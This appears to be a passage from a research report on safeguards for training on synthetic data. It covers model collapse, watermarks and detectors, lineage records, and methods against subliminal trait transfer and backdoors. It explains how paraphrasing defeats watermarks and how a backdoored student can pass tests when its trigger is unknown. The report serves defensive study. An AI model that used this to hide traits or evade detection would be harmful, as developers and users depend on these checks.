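One proposed safeguard uses a small network trained to select samples so that the error carried over from earlier rounds shrinks in every round, and shrinks most when it is large. It is meant to avoid collapse without ever-larger samples, but the proof assumes that the noise fades to zero over time, which normally does require larger samples. If the noise had a constant variance v and the filter halved the carried-over error each round, the variance of the error would settle at v/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33v. The error would still not grow without limit, but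 the model would never recover the original exactly.

Han and colleagues train the filter on samples that a person or program has labelled as good. If those samples are unrepresentative, the filter will favour the wrong data, much like the narrow filters that Qiao and colleagues studied.

A developer could instead estimate the risk before running any loop. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* does this in three steps:

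1. Train many models for one round each, on datasets containing different numbers of rare examples.
2. Measure how often each model produces the rare type.
3. Use these measurements to calculate the probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next dataset, then repeat the calculation for later rounds.

Only the first step requires training. The researchers forecast the chance that, after six rounds, a model would produce typical examples of a rare type at less than half their proper rate. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.6–5.7 percentage points for nine of ten simple generators, but by 16.4 points for the tenth, because its behaviour changed from round to round. A short trial run over several rounds revealed the problem.

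After six rounds of a test with pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. A developer who only counted bags would have missed this decline. Forecasts of this kind only cover groups that someone has defined, and each training set here had just 128 examples, so they are far from predicting which facts a language model will forget.

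### Watermarks, detectors and records

A developer can limit the share of synthetic data only if it knows which data are synthetic. It can keep records of the text its own models generate, but to identify synthetic text from the web it has to rely on a detector or on marks that other people left.

One common type of text watermark uses a secret key to label half of the vocabulary "green" at each step, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens. Human text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a count of 130 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

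If someone paraphrases the passage and replaces 60% of the tokens, the 80 remaining tokens include about 52 green ones, and the 120 new tokens include about 60. The total of 112 is no longer convincing evidence of a watermark, because about one human passage in 20 would score at least as high. Watermarks are also weak in text that leaves little choice of words, such as a short piece of code. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues add that few developers use them.

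Detectors need no cooperation from whoever generated the text. If 10% of pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, removing the flagged pages leaves a collection that is 1.1% AI-written. If paraphrasing lowers the detection rate to 60%, the remaining collection is 4.3% AI-written. If false alarms fall mainly on an unusual dialect or a formulaic style, the filter also removes some of the less common human writing it was supposed to protect.

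Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that state which device or program made it and how people edited it. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but screenshots do not include the record and some websites strip it from uploads, so a missing credential is not evidence that a person made the picture.

Several laws now require AI-generated content to be marked. China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and labels in file metadata. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2026, and the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed to 2 August 2026, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures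 in images, audio and video, but not in text.

These laws will help most with new material from companies that comply. They do little about people who remove the marks or run an open model without them. They also won't get labels onto AI text posted before the rules began. For old archives, the date a page was saved is a better guide than any label, since pages saved before late 2022 contain very little chatbot text.

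Records of model lineage are more useful for inherited traits than inspecting the text, which can't reliably show whether teacher and student are related. For each batch of data, such a record lists the model that wrote it, that model's base model and teachers, and any model that scored or filtered the results. A developer can use this to check whether the two models are related. But if a supplier conceals that its model learned from another company's, all later records that rely on the supplier's will also be incomplete.

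### Hidden traits that developers already suspect

Content filters can't guarantee that a dataset won't cause subliminal learning, because the examples that transmit a trait can all look harmless. Developers can instead change the teacher model or how the student model is trained.

The simplest precaution is to use a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal transfer has been reliable only between models with the same starting weights. This precaution does not give complete protection, as the *Imprinting* experiment showed, and it is impractical for a company that wants to train on its own models' outputs.

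If the developer knows the trait, it can use inoculation prompting, which Egan and colleagues describe as adding the prompt that produces the trait to the student's training examples. Suppose a teacher was instructed to love owls when it generated its numbers. If the student's training examples include the same instruction, it already helps the student predict the teacher's odd choices, so training needs to change the student's weights less. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This takes little effort, but it can't help with a trait that nobody has noticed, and the trait might return if a user's prompt resembled the original instruction.

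Yanagisawa and colleagues tried a method that does not depend on knowing the trait. They call it liminal training, and it penalises the student for moving away from the base model's predictions:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (distance from the base model's probabilities).

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This restrains the student early in training and leaves it free to learn the task later. The researchers tested five models with 1.5–8 billion parameters, using number lists and worked mathematics problems written by teacher models that favoured particular animals. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

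| Measure | Neutral teacher, ordinary training | Biased teacher, ordinary training | Biased teacher, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, after number lists | +0.03 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of naming the animal, after mathematics | −0.2 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics accuracy | +25.2 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Some individual results were weaker than the averages. In the mathematics test, Gemma-3-4B still became 4 points more likely to name the animal, down from 13, and Llama-3-8B lost 7 points of its accuracy gain. Still, the method was more consistent than rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. The penalty worked better when applied early in training than late, which suggests that students pick up much of the trait near the start.

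*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that a penalty on large weights increased subliminal learning, so a developer can't assume that every form of regularisation will help. Liminal training instead resists changes in the student's predictions, regardless of how much the weights change. It can't remove a fault that the base model already has.

### Finding a trait that nobody has named

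Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait in the student model's weights with a method called STIFLE. One suspect teacher model generates datasets for several tasks. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights changed.

The method assumes that the teacher's trait changes every copy by a similar amount, while useful skills vary with the task. In an invented example with four datasets, the trait and the skill each correspond to one direction in the weights.

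| Dataset | Change along the trait | Change along the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, but dividing by the variance makes it point almost entirely towards the trait. With real models the directions are unknown, so STIFLE does this for all directions at once by multiplying the average change by the inverse of a matrix of variances and covariances.

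Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate lies close to the trait under three assumptions. The trait must be more consistent across datasets than any useful skill. The trait's strength must be unrelated to how much each dataset draws on those skills. The task-specific parts of the changes must cancel out on average.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using favourite animals as the traits and ten kinds of data, including number lists, first names and news summaries. For each kind, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's weights. In every case they report, some amount of subtraction removed the preference without harming performance on the task. For the word and number lists, though, performance was judged only by whether the lists were in the right format.

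Changing the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could read such answers, guess the trait, and write a proper test for it. This is the method's most promising feature, because all the other methods that target a particular trait need someone to name the trait first.

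STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. A harmless stylistic habit could be just as consistent as a harmful disposition. The test used a single model and strong preferences that came from the same prompt for every task. STIFLE has not been tested on backdoors, which are a hard case because a behaviour that appears only with a trigger may not change every copy in the same way.

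### Putting the safeguards in order

Some safeguards have to come first, because a developer who has deleted the original data can't measure what has been lost. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, which discusses computer models of patients, recommends keeping a set of real examples out of training and setting a maximum ratio of synthetic to real data in advance.

| Step | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
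| 1. Set aside real examples for testing only, with rare groups well represented | Decline that averages conceal |
| 2. Record the source and lineage of every batch, and prefer an unrelated teacher | Traits passed between related models |
| 3. Generate from real documents, without cutting off unlikely words | Invented facts and lost variety |
| 4. Check the output with a verifier that does not share the teacher's errors, and compare pass rates by subject | False answers, and filters that remove rare material |
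| 5. Keep the old real data and cap the synthetic share | Errors that build up over rounds |
| 6. Train small trial students, compare their weight changes, and use an early penalty if the teacher is related | Hidden traits |
| 7. Test the finished student against a control | Whatever the earlier steps missed |

Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence, and the steps can interfere with one another. For example, a strict verifier in step 4 could remove the variety that step 3 preserves.

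The last step is necessary because a student's behaviour depends on the whole data mixture and on how the student is trained. A developer could have approved every batch and still produced a faulty model, as with the poisoned data that needed clean data to take effect or the preference pairs that made OLMo sycophantic.

The control should be a student trained in the same way on data from a different source, to isolate the teacher's effect. The tests should measure the student's overall accuracy, its knowledge of rare facts, and its confidence in its answers. They should also use several system prompts, since an inherited preference may not show under all of them. A student with a backdoor could still pass every test if the trigger is unknown, so the lineage record in step 2 is needed even after the student is finished.
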